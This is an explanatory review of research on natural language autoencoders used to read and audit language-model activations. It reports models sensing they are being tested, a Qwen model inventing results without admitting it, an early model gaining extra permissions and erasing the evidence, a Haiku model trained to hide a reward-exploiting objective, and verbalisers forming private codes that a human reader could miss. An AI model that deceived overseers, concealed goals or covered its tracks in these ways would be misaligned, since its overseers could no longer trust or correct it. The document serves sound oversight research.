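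One of the clearest successes involved a fault that came from flawed training data, not from any motive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The examples confirmed the explanation independently of the verbaliser.

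They then looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew when it was being tested. They had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations with users.

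The measure is sensitive to mistakes because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the highest figures, because the rate on real conversations was low. The measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rates were no higher, and sometimes lower, on more realistic versions of eleven evaluations.

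The descriptions could still contain the verbaliser's own guesses. A copy of Claude was trained on text about the same benchmarks, and might recognise one from its topic even if the subject did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a single activation leaves less room for such guesses, but they can't rule them out.

The verbaliser also missed suspicions that the subject had stated openly. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's own text revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. A description that shows no awareness is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

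A model that doesn't mention a suspicion isn't necessarily hiding it. Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing concealment by giving Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the result as false. The same check falsely flagged only about 1% of transcripts with no invented result, although results varied widely between training runs.

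They also describe an early version of Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's explanation of the model's activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. This explanation is unflattering and comes from a system closely related to the model, but a person reading the transcript might well have guessed the same.

### An audit by a copy of the accused

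The best test of inherited secrecy used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to pursue high reward-model scores and to hide this aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the autoencoder from that model, so it inherited the objective and the training against revealing it. They then trained the autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented Oxford study. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

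The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder but without the subject's training data, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools and no autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of these habits and found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias.

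The copy's inherited training against disclosure therefore didn't stop it from disclosing. But that training had penalised admissions in conversation, which is a very different task from describing a vector. If a model kept a secret because disclosure would harm its goal, a copy with the same goal might also have a reason to leave the secret out of its descriptions.

Being a copy may even have helped the verbaliser, because its weights had absorbed the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew out this hidden knowledge. It is less clear whether the verbaliser read the objective from the activations or remembered the study when it encountered a chocolate recipe. Researchers could check by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku writing such a recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the idea would be coming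 from the explainer. It could still be a useful lead, but it would be weak evidence of what the subject was computing at the time.

Other details make the success less impressive. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. At a success rate of 13%, ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the auditor would have to recognise it among the wrong ones. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

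### False claims and private codes

Verbalisers often make false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the original text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, because true claims recur more often.

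These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was thinking could be more accurate than these or less. Most of the errors look like confabulation. For example, a description might name the wrong Korean king in a passage about Korean history.

False claims would be more worrying if the two copies used them as a code. The verbaliser could then give the reconstructor complete information without giving it to a human reader, so the argument that completeness makes the verbaliser honest would fail. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards any wording that the reconstructor can use.

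Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Each change lowered the share of variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Short summaries lowered it much more, but they also removed information. In early experiments without the Claude-written summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved, so an unreadable code is possible if nothing prevents it.

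*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also found little sign of a code when an uninvolved model reworded the descriptions. But it found that reconstruction is poor at detecting individual false claims. Given an activation, the reconstructor ranked the true description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the true description with one claim made false, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons, that result is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

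Rewording can't expose every kind of code, because a false statement translated into French is still the same false statement. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used small models and artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor learned to use false statements as signals. Between 53% and 89% of the coded statements affected the reconstruction. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, only 8% to 23% did, while true statements kept their effect. An auditor could use the same substitution to test a full-sized autoencoder. If the new reconstructor came from a version of the model without the suspected goal, it might also expose assumptions the original pair left unstated.

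Dingeto also examined a published autoencoder for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and could show that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

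### Where other Claude models had a part

Models from the same family as the subject also helped to train and test the Claude verbalisers. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that gave the verbalisers their starting style, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether their claims were true, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports on the model with the hidden objective. Bazzani and Mossing studied Qwen, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the summaries and Opus 4.8 as the main judge. In their improved version, Opus 4.8 also supplied a reward for true claims.

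Using Claude to judge an explainer of Claude creates a familiarity threat. Two Anthropic researchers checked part of this work by grading 186 descriptions by hand, and they agreed with the automated grader for test awareness 97% of the time. They also used 22 hand-graded audit reports to adjust the other grader. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they can't detect errors that every available judge would overlook.

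Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the starting summaries introduce unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how long such biases last by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary that Claude wrote for a small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it used space without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers had Claude work praise of Carthage into the text of the summaries, the praise also disappeared almost entirely.

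The result was different when the autoencoder started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 of the variance, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. An autoencoder that started from honest summaries explained 0.70 of the variance, and 7.6% of its claims were true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Even in the false summaries, Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. These small autoencoders were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

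The Carthage result is reassuring about irrelevant additions but not about omissions. If Claude's summaries never mentioned an assistant's concealed motives, training would have no wasted words to remove. The verbaliser would have to start mentioning them on its own, and would keep doing so only if it helped the reconstructor.

### Starting before the goal

An auditor can reduce what an explainer inherits from the subject by building it from an earlier version of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention in an appendix that they typically build their explainers for leading Claude models from the version that begins reinforcement learning or from one saved early in that stage. The explainers seem to work well on other versions of the same model, though the researchers didn't study this carefully.

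If the subject acquired a goal late in reinforcement learning, an explainer built from an earlier snapshot would start without it. Training the explainer to describe the finished model's activations wouldn't directly teach it to pursue that goal. But the explainer would share any goal or blind spot present when the snapshot was saved, including one from pretraining. Developers wouldn't know when an unknown goal arose, so they would need to keep several snapshots.

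*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that an explainer built from a copy of a model can detect what the model learned in later fine-tuning. Activation oracles are explainers that answer questions about activations instead of writing open descriptions. They learn from examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions. The researchers trained them only on activations from an original model, then applied them to fine-tuned copies. Some of those copies gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

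Asking an oracle a question can also lead it to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording moved their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and they give more weight to unprompted descriptions. Oracles often answer confidently when they are wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, without detecting anything further about the model.

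Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, largely ruled this out for the secret-word models. They took autoencoders built for four original models and applied them, without further training, to copies fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. On prompts that were identical for all three words, the right word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The information must have come from the activations, and an explainer that had not been trained to conceal a word could still read it.

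A secret word is much simpler than a goal, and this fine-tuning changed the models only slightly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested larger changes. An autoencoder for the original Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned copies, but was unusable on a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. After Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned to conceal a word, the share of variance that the original model's autoencoder explained fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The older explainer was therefore less accurate on the prompts related to the new training. An auditor could use that drop as a warning that a conversation brings out something new in the subject, even if the explainer's text doesn't describe it.

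An explainer can also be built from a different model than the one it explains. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts other models' activations into a form that an autoencoder built for Qwen can read, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one explainer for several model families. Both preserve the general subject of a text well, but in one example from the first study, a description of cancer-prevention trials became one about prostate-cancer imaging when the activation came from a different model.

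| Where the explainer starts | What it shares with the subject | How well it reads the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The finished subject | All its goals, blind spots and trained denials | Led to the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of audits |
| An earlier snapshot | Whatever the subject had learned by then | Apparently well, but without a careful study |
| The original model, before fine-tuning | Everything except the fine-tuning | Named secret words at 14% to 27% of positions, but failed after heavy retraining |
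| Another model, with an adapter | The general design and much public text | Descriptions fell into the right one of nine classes 85% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% for its own model |

The rows come from different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the explainers. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence on shared components, control and access to the evidence, and take the lowest of the three grades. By that standard, a copy of the fully trained subject model is hardly independent, even though the copy's training gives it a different incentive. An earlier snapshot is more independent, but only with respect to what the subject learned later.

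Developers could measure how much it matters whether an explainer is built from the finished model or an earlier snapshot. They could give a model a goal late in training, without teaching it to deny the goal, then build one explainer from the finished model and another from a snapshot saved just before the goal was added. Both explainers would train on the same activations and describe the same conversations. If only the explainer from the earlier snapshot mentioned the goal, the other had probably inherited a reason or habit of omitting it. If only the explainer from the finished model mentioned the goal, its inherited knowledge would help an auditor more than the earlier snapshot's greater separation from the model.
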